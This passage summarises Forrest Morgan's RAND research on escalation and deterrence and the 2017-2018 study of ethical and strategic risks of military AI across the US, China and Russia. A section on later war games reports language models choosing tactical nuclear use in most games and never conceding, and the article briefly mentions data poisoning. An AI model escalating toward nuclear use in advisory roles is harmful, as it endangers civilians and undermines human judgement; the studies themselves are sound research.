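# Forrest E. Morgan and RAND's study of ethical concerns in military AI

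## Forrest Morgan's work on escalation and deterrence, 2003 to 2018

Forrest E. Morgan is a political scientist and retired US Air Force officer. From 2003 to 2019 he worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that runs the Air Force's federally funded center for studies and analyses. Much of what he wrote there is about how limited wars escalate into larger ones and what governments can do about it. Near the end of his time there, he led a team of seven on military artificial intelligence. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) examined the legal and moral objections to using AI in war, and what China and Russia were doing in the field. The comparison with rivals is the main reason to read the report, because an ethical limit on weapons is a greater disadvantage when an opponent ignores it, and Morgan had spent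 about fifteen years studying how opponents react to each other's forces.

Morgan came to RAND after 27 years in the Air Force. According to his Carnegie Mellon University faculty page, *Forrest Morgan*, he served as a signals intelligence analyst and a space operations officer, and later on the strategy and policy staff at the Pentagon and as a professor at the Air Force's school for strategists. He holds a doctorate in policy studies from the University of Maryland. He has taught at Carnegie Mellon since 2017 and retired from RAND in 2019, before the AI report was made public. RAND's page *Forrest E. Morgan* lists about thirty titles published between 2006 and 2020. Several are summaries of the same project, and only one has artificial intelligence in its title.

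### A definition and three mechanisms

Morgan's work on escalation grew out of Pentagon war games. From the late 1990s, a growing number of these games ended in uncontrolled escalation, even though the scripts called for limited American intervention against much weaker imaginary enemies. In *Dancing with the Bear*, Morgan (2012) recalled that analysts at first blamed overaggressive players on the enemy team, or suspected that the futuristic weapons in some scenarios were escalatory by nature. But the games kept escalating even when the players and scenarios changed. After a game in 2004 surprised even the people running it, the Air Force's chief of staff, General John Jumper, approved a RAND study, which Morgan, Karl Mueller and three others published as *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008).

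Morgan and his co-authors define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. These thresholds are hard to judge because they exist in people's minds. The two sides may not share them, and a government may not know its own until someone crosses it. In NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose cruise missiles for an air-defense target in western Bosnia only because they suited the job. Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles used in that war and took them for a major escalation. Italy also refused to let the United States base F-117 stealth fighters on its territory during the conflict because it thought this would be highly escalatory. American officers saw little political difference between dropping a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and dropping the same bomb from an F-16.

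Older terms classify escalation by direction. Vertical escalation raises the intensity of the fighting, for example through new kinds of weapons or targets, and horizontal escalation widens its geography. Morgan and his co-authors keep both terms and add a political dimension for changes such as more extreme war aims, but they find the labels of limited use. The Doolittle Raid of 1942, in which American aircraft bombed Tokyo when the war had not yet reached it, could count as vertical, horizontal or both. They think it more useful to ask how a combatant came to cross the threshold, because the remedy depends on the answer.

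In deliberate escalation, a combatant knowingly crosses a line because it expects to gain by it. Often the gain is military, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British war economy. Sometimes the aim is to send a message. The United States stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to suggest that worse would follow. Since deliberate escalation is a choice, the remedy is deterrence, but Morgan and his co-authors see limits to threats of punishment. An enemy that cares more about the outcome will bear more pain, and may also doubt that the less committed side will carry out its threat. Morgan and his co-authors prefer to back such threats with denial, meaning visible defenses that convince the enemy its escalation would not work. These measures have to be defensive rather than attacks on the enemy that could escalate the war. Fighter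 patrols over one's own cities and air strikes on the enemy's bomber bases both protect those cities, but the strikes may cross a threshold if nobody has yet bombed the enemy's homeland.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not realize it is crossing the other's threshold. The political scientist Barry Posen gave the best-known example in the 1980s. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have routinely attacked Soviet air-defense radars and missile submarines. Moscow might have seen its early warning and surviving nuclear forces wearing away and concluded that it had to use nuclear weapons soon or lose the chance. Deterrence does not help here because the side that escalates does not realize it is choosing to. That side needs information, so the RAND monograph advises leaders to make the enemy's thresholds an intelligence priority and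 to state their own plainly.

The co-authors admit that this advice has drawbacks. Declaring a threshold can reveal a weakness. No Soviet leader, for example, could have warned publicly, as an American academic could, that conventional war might leave the Soviet Union open to a nuclear first strike. A clever enemy can also find ways around a declared threshold.

Accidental escalation comes from events that leaders did not intend. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Because the category depends on what national leaders intended, it covers more than malfunctions and navigation errors, and the co-authors also include the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. To reduce the risk of accidents, they recommend managing one's own forces well through clear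 rules of engagement, training, discipline, and reliable command and control, though these measures cannot eliminate it.

These remedies can work against each other. Forces that stand ready to respond at once may deter an attack, but they are more prone to accidents. Reassuring an opponent, so that nobody crosses a threshold by mistake, may convince it that it can escalate safely. A commander therefore has to judge which mechanism is the more likely danger in a given crisis, and the framework has no formula for that. Its evidence comes from historical cases, a reading of Chinese military writings and two structured exercises with experts, one on Taiwan and one on a collapse of Pakistan's government. This evidence is enough to show that all three mechanisms occur, but not how often each one does or how well the remedies work.

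### Korea, 1950

China's entry into the Korean War is the book's leading case of inadvertent escalation. In late 1950, United Nations forces under American command had driven the North Korean army out of the South and were advancing into the North. The UN side dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to communicate that it would fight, but too subtly, and it did not realize that the United States had missed the message. As UN troops approached the Yalu River, which forms the border with China, the Chinese army crossed into Korea and reversed the course of the war. Two more years of attrition followed.

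Historians long assumed that China's threshold for entering the Korean War was the Yalu. Morgan and his co-authors cite later work by Thomas Christensen, who concluded from Chinese records that it was probably the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North from South. If he is right, China would have entered the war even if American leaders had been careful to halt the advance well short of its border.

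Korea does not fit the category perfectly because the risk could be foreseen. Somebody had thought of Chinese intervention, and China had tried to give a warning. The co-authors allow that the categories blur when leaders consider a danger but badly misjudge it, as seems to have happened in Korea. The remedy is still much the same, with a blunter warning from China and more effort by the United States to find out what China would tolerate.

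China then committed its army on a huge scale but did not allow its air force to strike targets south of the 38th parallel. Morgan and his RAND colleagues read this as an attempt to keep the war from spreading and to avoid air attacks on China itself. They also suspect that China avoided escalating in the air because American superiority was greatest there.

### Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

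That kind of mixture is hard to describe with the escalation ladder, the best-known image in the field. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs, from the onset of a crisis to all-out nuclear war. He argued that the United States could keep wars limited through "escalation dominance", the ability to escalate in a way that hurts the enemy when the enemy cannot usefully do the same. Morgan objected that real opponents do not share a ladder or know which rung the other is on, and that they often escalate without meaning to. A cornered enemy also tends to find some way to inflict more harm, however weak it looked beforehand.

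Morgan thought the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of brinkmanship was more realistic than Kahn's theory. Schelling argued that in a crisis, the side more willing to run a shared risk of losing control can force the other to back down. But Morgan thought the theory had little practical use, because it requires a government to approach the edge of nuclear war on purpose. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, neither superpower wanted to do that again, and both mostly avoided direct conflict.

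In 2012, when most Western analysts dismissed the idea of war with Russia, Morgan called their neglect of it a potentially dangerous blind spot. Russia resented NATO's expansion, had weak conventional forces, and had more nuclear weapons than any other country. Morgan did not think the West could simply go on avoiding conflict, because if Russia threatened states that the West had promised to protect, avoidance would mean abandoning them. He proposed "threshold management", which means working out each side's stakes and thresholds and fighting in a way that stays within them. His most concrete advice was that NATO should seek only a form of victory that leaves room for compromise and does not threaten the survival of the Russian state or its leaders. He also warned that skill in managing escalation cannot make up for caring much less than the enemy does about the issue at hand.

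In *Confronting Emergent Nuclear-Armed Regional Adversaries* (2015), Morgan, Orletsky and colleagues examined whether the United States could destroy a hostile state's small nuclear arsenal before that state used it. They concluded that the odds of success would probably never be high enough for American leaders to permit the attempt. Such a state is most exposed when it has just acquired its first few weapons, and much less so once it can put them on ballistic missiles. Morgan and his colleagues were more hopeful about conventional war. They thought US forces should be able to manage escalation in some such conflicts, provided that the United States threatens neither the enemy regime's survival nor its nuclear deterrent.

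That condition is hard to meet, because a regime that is losing badly may believe its survival is at stake whatever Washington intends, and thresholds can change during a war.

### Satellites and long-range weapons

Morgan also studied how military forces themselves can make a crisis worse. The 2008 monograph had noted that a system makes a tempting target if it greatly helps its owner but is hard to defend, and it gave American satellites as the likely example. *Deterrence and first-strike stability in space* (Morgan, 2010) developed this point using the concept of first-strike stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains enough by attacking first to be tempted to do so. Satellites weaken this stability because potential enemies understand how much US conventional forces gain from them, and a growing number of those enemies are acquiring the means to attack them. An opponent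 that expects war can therefore weaken the whole American force by attacking satellites early, and the more it expects war, the more attractive that attack becomes.

In the early decades of the space age, neither superpower could threaten the other's satellites except by the crude method of setting off nuclear weapons in space, according to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Morgan's *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space* (2010). Morgan judged in 2010 that stability in space appeared to be eroding and that the United States should act to strengthen it. In *Gaming Space* (2018), he and four colleagues at RAND developed a method for assessing whether particular defenses for satellites would help deterrence. Tretter's *Exploring Factors for U.S.-Russia Crisis Stability in Space* (2025) found that Russian theorists' tolerance for risk had stayed fairly constant since 2014, with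 some signs that it might be rising as Russian planning for war in space became more explicit.

*Crisis Stability and Long-Range Strike* (Morgan, 2013) compares strike fighters, bombers, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles to determine which long-range weapons a government should want to have on hand during a crisis. According to a summary in DefenceTalk, the United States has to posture its forces to deter aggression without implying that an attack is imminent, while also limiting its own vulnerability to surprise attack. These demands conflict because moving aircraft close to an opponent shows resolve but can look like preparation for a strike, and may put the aircraft within reach of one. Leaders also have more room to change their minds with bombers than with ballistic missiles, because a bomber crew can turn back on the way to the target, while a missile generally cannot once launched.

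### The Air Force's question of 2017

The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources commissioned a RAND study of the ethical implications of military AI and of how AI might change the character of war. The team worked from October 2017 to September 2018 and submitted its draft in October 2018, but the report was not released publicly until March 2020. According to the preface, the text does not describe the state of the subject at the time of publication.

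Morgan and colleagues had five questions to answer: what military uses of AI existed or would emerge within 10 to 15 years; what legal, moral or ethical issues they would raise; what China and Russia were pursuing; whether ethical or cultural limits left the United States, China or Russia with weaknesses that others could exploit; and how the Air Force could get the benefits of AI while reducing the risks. The questions reflected a worry that the United States would be at a disadvantage in a future war if it limited its own use of AI and its rivals did not.

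In his studies of escalation, Morgan mostly treated restraint as a tool, one of the ways a state keeps a limited war limited. The Air Force was asking about restraint as a handicap. The same policy can be both, and this tension runs through the RAND study, from the strategic risks it lists to its advice on matching an adversary's autonomy. The older framework also had a gap, because its claim that people escalate and weapons do not is harder to maintain when a machine chooses the target. Morgan and his co-authors had called that claim almost axiomatic in 2008, while adding that faster weapons let a force cross thresholds sooner.

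The debate about such machines has its own vocabulary. An autonomous weapon, or lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), is a weapon that can select and attack targets without a human authorizing each attack. What separates one design from another is the place of the human in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing:

- **Semiautonomous (human in the loop).** The weapon may find targets, but a person must authorize each attack.
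- **Supervised autonomous (human on the loop).** The weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Fully autonomous (human out of the loop).** The weapon attacks by itself and no person can intervene in the engagement.

A single air-defense battery could in principle work in any of these ways. Its operator might approve every shot, watch it fire and be able to shut it off, or have no means of stopping it once the engagement begins. A supervisor's control depends on having time to intervene, so in a two-second engagement, a person on the loop may have little more control than a person out of it.

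The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. Its rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Since 2014, states have debated whether autonomous weapons can comply with these rules and whether new ones are needed. These debates take place in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

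## The risks of military AI identified in the 2017–2018 study

Morgan and colleagues reviewed the literature on military AI and then interviewed 29 people, 24 of them with a fixed set of questions and five informally. Of the 24, 17 were experts on AI, five on China and four on Russia, with some overlap. Because the study looked 10 to 15 years ahead, the team set aside artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match or surpass people across intellectual work. The risks they describe therefore come from weapons and software that armed forces might plausibly buy.

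Each interview began with open questions and then moved to short fictional vignettes. In one, a missile circles over an enemy base and waits for a person to approve each target, but if it loses contact with its operators, it attacks any air-defense radar that switches on. In a variant, the base is next to homes and schools. In another vignette, the United States is fighting a limited war over some islands, and a computer that predicts the enemy's moves recommends a preemptive attack on bases in the enemy's homeland. The interviewers asked whether each story was plausible, what could go wrong, and what the United States would risk by doing without the technology.

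The experts mentioned faster decisions as a benefit 13 times, more than any other benefit. The risk they mentioned most often, seven times, was making decisions too fast. When the interviewers asked specifically about ethics, 11 experts worried that machines would make decisions that a person should make, and nine worried that people would trust the machines too much.

These counts reflect what came to mind in an hour's conversation and indicate little about how likely each danger is. The experts used different definitions of AI and time horizons from zero to 30 years, and the interviewers did not have time to ask everyone every question. The team did not count the answers to the vignettes. It found that the experts' answers about benefits were fairly consistent with one another, scoring 0.75 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect consistency, but their answers about risks scored 0.13.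 With only 24 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that there is no general worry about military AI that some experts have more of than others.

### Ethical and legal objections

Morgan and his colleagues drew on their interviews and the published debate to sort the risks into ethical, operational and strategic ones. Much of the ethical debate is about whether a machine can obey the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argued that a machine cannot read the small signs, such as body language, that distinguish a frightened civilian from an attacker. This matters most in cities, where fighters often wear no uniform. Judging proportionality seems even harder, because critics doubt that anyone can reduce it to a calculation. If the critics are right, existing law already forbids fully autonomous weapons.

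The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied that some autonomous weapons might break the law, but that this does not make the whole category illegal. People can use almost any weapon unlawfully. On the open ocean, or against an isolated military target, there may be no civilians nearby and so no difficult judgment to make. This seems a good answer to the claim that all autonomous weapons are already illegal. But in his examples the machine does not need the abilities that critics say it lacks, so they do little to justify using such a weapon in a city.

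The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* instead holds that the rules bind people and "do not impose obligations on the weapons themselves". A commander would then have to judge, before launching the weapon, whether its likely attacks would be lawful. Some critics think this still rules out fully autonomous weapons, because no person would judge whether each attack was lawful.

A second objection is that nobody could be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Critics argue that it makes no sense to punish a machine, that the commander did not choose the target, and that the programmer did not choose to use the weapon. They fear that this "accountability gap" would weaken the law's deterrent effect. The main reply comes from the same passage of the manual, which requires whoever uses the weapon to refrain if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and adds that the duty to take precautions may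 be greater when the weapon is more autonomous. That would cover a reckless commander, but it helps less when the weapon does something nobody could reasonably have expected. Critics also say it is unclear who counts as the "user".

The objection from dignity would apply even if the machines never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that "death by algorithm" treats people as interchangeable, because a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told the Senate that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. The counterargument is that fear and anger lead soldiers to kill civilians, and a machine has neither. Human Rights Watch answers that a machine has no compassion either, and that compassion is one of the best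 protections civilians have.

Morgan and colleagues leave the question of dignity open. The argument about emotions does not really settle it, because that argument is about how many civilians die, while Heyns objected to the way they die. Better accuracy would not persuade someone who agrees with Heyns, though his objection will not persuade anyone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters.

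The study also lists threats to privacy and human rights, since facial recognition and large-scale data analysis can help armies find targets and also help autocrats find dissidents.

### Operational failures

Much recent AI relies on deep neural networks, software that learns patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Operators often cannot work out why the software produced a particular answer. Testing helps less than it does with simpler machines, because a test range does not contain everything the system will meet in a war. Operators who do not understand a system may refuse to use it, or use it badly.

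They may also trust it too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, led to some of the worst accidents in the study.

An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from. Other attacks exploit a finished system. For example, researchers have altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's vision software failed to recognize it. AI may also help defend against such attacks, and the authors do not claim to know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

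Systems that work properly on their own can cause accidents when they interact. During the Gulf War of 1991, the crew of the battleship USS *Missouri* believed that an Iraqi missile was coming and fired chaff, which confuses radar. On the nearby USS *Jarrett*, a Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles, was set to find targets by itself. It detected the chaff and opened fire, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody was hurt. Testing the gun or the chaff alone might never have revealed the problem.

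### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In 2003, during the war in Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed two crew members. In another incident that year, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy aircraft for an Iraqi missile and killed the pilot.

People were on the loop in both cases. Morgan and colleagues attribute the deaths to automation bias, meaning that the supervisors trusted the system and let it make a catastrophic mistake. They cite a study by John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory, who found that a major factor in friendly-fire incidents during the war was operators "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

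To save the Navy pilot, a supervisor would have had to doubt that the object was a missile, find evidence against it, and stop the engagement, all before a real missile would have hit. Hesitating over a real missile could also get people on the supervisor's own side killed. The supervisor therefore has the authority to overrule the machine but very little reason to do so, and the machine becomes harder to doubt the more often it has been right.

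Two incidents are too few to show how often supervision fails. Requiring a person to fire each shot does not guarantee that mistakes will be prevented either. In 1988, a human operator on the USS *Vincennes* fired the missiles that brought down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner.

### Strategic risks

Some critics worry that autonomous weapons will make wars more common. A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may use force sooner. Human Rights Watch argues that civilians in the battle zone would then bear more of the harm. Keeping soldiers out of danger is also one of the main attractions of these weapons, so it would be hard to remove the risk without losing the benefit. This is an argument from incentives, and the study gives no example of a war that began this way.

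Another fear is a "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs interacting at high speed sharply lowered American share prices within minutes. If two armies deploy autonomous weapons close to each other, the machines could exchange fire before diplomats have time to act. The resulting escalation could be inadvertent, because a weapon may not be sensitive to an enemy's political thresholds, or accidental, because it may malfunction. The other side might not be able to tell whether a person had ordered the attack.

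Speed, the benefit the experts named most often, is not always an advantage. Morgan and colleagues point out that in a standoff it may be better to give an opponent time to back down. They also doubt that faster decisions always help in battle, because moving troops and equipment often takes much longer than deciding where to send them.

Many of the people who build the technology worry about its proliferation. Private companies and academics do much of the research and publish a lot of it, so small states and terrorists may be able to adapt it cheaply. AI scientists warned in a 2015 open letter that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and almost 4,000 researchers had signed the letter by the time of the study.

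The most serious risk on the list concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI became good enough at analyzing surveillance data to find all of an enemy's launchers, an attacker could hope to destroy them in a single strike. Even the belief that this was possible might lead the enemy to attack, since a state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first. Morgan had already studied this problem, known as first-strike stability, in space.

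### Why human control is hard to specify

Most proposals for reducing these risks amount to keeping people in control, but it is difficult to say what that requires. A weapon's category can depend on a software setting. Aegis, a combat system on American warships, has semiautonomous modes and a supervised autonomous mode called Auto-Special, and the crew can switch between them by pushing a button. An outsider who inspected the ship would see the same radar and missiles either way. Some of the experts thought that states might refrain from using autonomous weapons as long as their enemies also refrained, but this restraint is fragile if states cannot tell which setting their enemies are using.

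Combat can also create pressure to reduce human control over weapons. In one vignette, enemy robotic vehicles fire on their own, while American ones must wait for permission and are taking heavy damage because of the delay. American leaders would have to decide whether to authorize a software change that lets their vehicles fire without permission. Jamming creates a similar problem, since a supervisor who has lost contact with a weapon cannot stop it. And if a person launches a missile that circles for hours and strikes several targets, it is unclear whether the decision to launch puts that person in the loop for every strike.

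Whether a human is in the loop is an even poorer guide to the risks of software that only gives advice. Suppose a program searches drone video and marks a building as an enemy hideout. An analyst passes this on, and a commander several levels up orders a strike, perhaps without knowing that software picked the building. People approved and carried out the attack, so no autonomous weapon was involved, but a mistake by the program could still get the wrong people killed.

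Many advocates of regulation want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped develop the idea, argued that this control must begin with a weapon's design, continue during attacks, and include ways of holding people responsible afterward. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2017, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats objected that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. They said that weapons should do what commanders intend, and that more autonomy can sometimes help them do so.

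Both formulas are meant to apply throughout a weapon's life, and both depend on a vague adjective. Morgan and colleagues say the Pentagon's version also needs a clearer definition. The formulas differ in practice when a missile searches for warships in an empty stretch of sea. A commander who chose the area, the time limit and the type of target has arguably exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody can call the missile back. Roff and Moyes think some control should continue during the attack. The Pentagon's wording leaves more room for full autonomy, and how much more depends on who decides what is "appropriate".

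### Later war games with language models

Experiments since the study have tested whether AI that advises leaders, or stands in for them, tends to recommend escalation. This is only one part of the concern about escalation, and the experiments do not test a flash war between weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention, and secretly chose one of 30 actions on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

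At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the ladder. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but did so in every game with a time limit. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident raised a less extreme choice to the top of the ladder. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

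These results are alarming, but the rules explain some of them. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so the rules favored escalating over conceding. There were only 21 games, with no human players for comparison, and the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because the scenarios changed with them. Still, the games show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of how it will act in another.

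*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more caution. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on written scenarios with a fixed list of answers, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 percent. But these were single questions, with no opponent to respond and no option such as private negotiation. This study had no human comparison group either.

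The two results differ less than they appear to, because one is a percentage of games and the other is a percentage of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. That is still far below 95 percent, and the rest of the gap probably has to do with the rules, the deadlines and an opponent who also escalates.

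The models' inconsistency may be the more useful finding for the study's concern about advisory software. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

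## What the study found in the United States, China and Russia

The Air Force had asked whether ethical limits would hold it back but not its rivals. Morgan and colleagues compared the weapons and policies of the United States, China and Russia as they saw them in 2018, and asked the American public what it would accept. They knew less about China and Russia than about the United States, because they relied on official statements, procurement notices, press reports and a few experts for those two countries. They warned that some Russian claims could be exaggerated.

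### American caution about attack

By 2018 the US Navy had for decades let machines fire in defense of its ships, because incoming missiles may be too fast or too numerous for a crew to approve each shot. It had used the Phalanx gun since around 1980 and the Aegis combat system since 1983.

Offensive weapons with the same autonomy saw less use. One version of the Tomahawk missile could fly to an area of sea, circle, find a ship and attack it without human involvement. According to the study, the Navy kept it in that configuration only briefly, never used it that way, and withdrew it for fear that it would hit the wrong target. The HARM, a missile that homes in on air-defense radars, also seeks its own target, but generally one that an operator has already identified. American forces have used it extensively.

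Morgan and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Speed is worth less to an attacker, who can choose when and where to fight. An attacker can also call off a strike that would endanger civilians, while defenders may have no such choice, so we tend to give them more latitude. They add that accidents had made American officers wary. In a 1996 exercise, for example, a Japanese ship was supposed to fire its Phalanx gun at a target towed by a US Navy aircraft. The gun locked onto the aircraft instead and destroyed it, though the crew ejected and survived.

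The two reasons are plausible, but they do not fit the accidents very well. Most of the accidents in the study involved defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot, which the United States kept. Caution also did not end every offensive project. The Navy dropped its experimental X-47B drone over its cost and lack of stealth, after it had landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refueled in the air in 2015. The United States was also developing a new anti-ship missile, the LRASM, meant to select and attack targets even when jamming cut it off from its operators. The authors thought it might have to be fully autonomous, depending on how specific its instructions were.

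Most American investment was going into "autonomy at rest", the study's term for software that analyzes or advises but does not act in the physical world. Work of this kind was already under way around 1991, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, partly tested a program meant to rewrite the US nuclear war plan in three days instead of 18 months. The project ended when the Soviet Union collapsed.

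### China's proposed ban

At the CCW talks in 2018, China called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It was also working on stealthy attack drones, swarms, armed robot vehicles and a 30-meter robot warship. Chinese military writers hoped that AI would become a "digital staff officer" that helps commanders plan operations. Morgan and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous Chinese weapon in service or in development, but they could not verify in every case that a person had to authorize fire.

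China's position paper listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. The authors treat them as cumulative, so that a weapon has to have all five to count. Aegis in Auto-Special, its most autonomous mode, is a good test:

| China's criterion | What it requires | Aegis in Auto-Special |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload sufficient to kill | Meets it |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably fails, since the crew supervises |
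| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Fails, since the crew can stop it |
| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Fails, since it responds to threats that the crew has specified |
| Evolution | The weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations | Fails, since it follows programmed rules |

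Morgan and colleagues concluded that China's proposed ban would probably not affect any current or planned American or Chinese weapon. They base this on the criterion that a banned weapon must be impossible to terminate, which seems to be enough to support the conclusion. A missile that nobody can recall would meet that criterion, but the ban would not cover it unless it also learned and changed its behavior unpredictably. The fourth criterion requires that the weapon kill regardless of its target. Such a weapon already violates the rule of distinction, so China was largely proposing to ban something that was already illegal.

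Morgan and his coauthors could not tell whether China had real humanitarian worries or wanted credit for supporting arms control while making it ineffective. They did find a reason for caution that has little to do with ethics. The Chinese army serves the Communist Party, and its leaders do not like to delegate. In 2017 the authorities shut down two Chinese chatbots after they gave answers disloyal to the party. Morgan's team thought generals would mainly want to know whether a machine or an indoctrinated soldier would carry out orders more reliably.

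Would China keep to a ban if it signed one? Its record on arms treaties is mixed:

- **Blinding lasers.** China joined the 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind permanently, and stopped making one, the ZM-87. It has since developed lasers that reportedly blind people only temporarily, and Chinese lasers have harassed American aircraft. The authors judged that China had kept to the letter of the agreement, if not the spirit.
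- **Landmines and cluster munitions.** China never joined the treaties against these weapons. It makes large quantities of both and does not hide it.
- **Biological weapons.** China joined the treaty in 1984, but in 2002 and 2006 the US State Department said that it appeared to have an active program. By 2010 the department was complaining only about research with possible military uses and about China's failure to account for its older program.

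China showed more restraint where it had signed treaties than where it had not. This is weaker evidence of the treaties' effect than it seems, because governments tend to sign treaties whose limits they expect to find acceptable. China may have given up blinding lasers because it had little interest in them. The authors concede that nobody can know what China would have done without the treaties, though they think its weapons would probably have been more dangerous.

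Morgan and his colleagues conclude that supporting China's proposal might be in Washington's interest. American policy was already stricter than the proposed ban, so signing would require little change from the United States. China had almost no system for checking whether new weapons were lawful, and a treaty might oblige it to create one. Once China had accepted some obligation, other states could press it to accept more. Morgan and his colleagues suggest that American negotiators try to remove the requirement that a weapon be able to learn before the ban applies to it.

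I think the argument is better than it first sounds, but it has a gap.

A ban that covers almost no weapons could make all the others look approved. Dropping the learning requirement would help only a little, because the ban would still cover only indiscriminate weapons. If negotiators also dropped the requirement that weapons be indiscriminate, the treaty might start to have an effect, but it might then cover the LRASM, and signing would no longer be easy for the United States. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a software change can make a weapon autonomous.

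### Russia between calculation and distrust

Russia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Its delegation argued that nobody had properly defined them and that existing law was enough. It accepted the need for a "due level of human control" but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. It also suggested that algorithms written by people could count as human control, which would make the requirement almost meaningless.

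The experts interviewed for the study thought that ethics was a low priority in Moscow, far below catching up with the United States. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, said that Russia did not yet see AI as an ethical issue because its forces had so little autonomous technology. There was also little public debate. Igor Popov, a retired Russian colonel, complained in a military journal that the defense ministry told the public nothing about such questions.

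Russia lacked money and talent. By one estimate in the study, the state spent about $36 million a year on AI projects between 2007 and 2017, compared with about $200 million a year for the US government. These figures leave out secret military work, so the real gap is uncertain. Russia ranked 33rd in the world for AI publications, and half of its doctoral students hoped to move abroad. It had not yet fielded a large armed drone of the kind the United States had flown in combat since 2001. But a shortage of soldiers made robots attractive, and some uses of AI, such as fake videos, are cheap.

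An episode from the Cold War helps show why the authors found it hard to predict how far Russia would trust machines. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model called RYAN to compare Soviet and American power. Citing a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisers, the authors write that the KGB and military leaders would have recommended a preemptive nuclear attack if Soviet strength had fallen below 40 percent of American strength. The model's results added to Soviet leaders' growing fear that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

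On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he thought the system had been rushed into service. He correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, Petrov had a specific reason to distrust the warning.

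Morgan and colleagues suggest that close calls like this may have made the Russian military healthily skeptical of automation. Their experts doubted that Russia would take people out of the loop entirely. But this guess about Russian military culture rests on events from 35 years earlier, and newer evidence suggested otherwise. Some Russian officers claimed a planning system they had tried in exercises could run many command centers with relatively little human help. Russia was also about to buy Bylina, a system that chooses targets for electronic jamming and sends orders to units while officers watch.

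Morgan and his co-authors expected any Russian restraint to disappear if Moscow believed that its survival was at stake. They argued that people accept more autonomy when they feel more threatened. They had a survey of Americans to test this, but none of Russians.

### What Americans would accept

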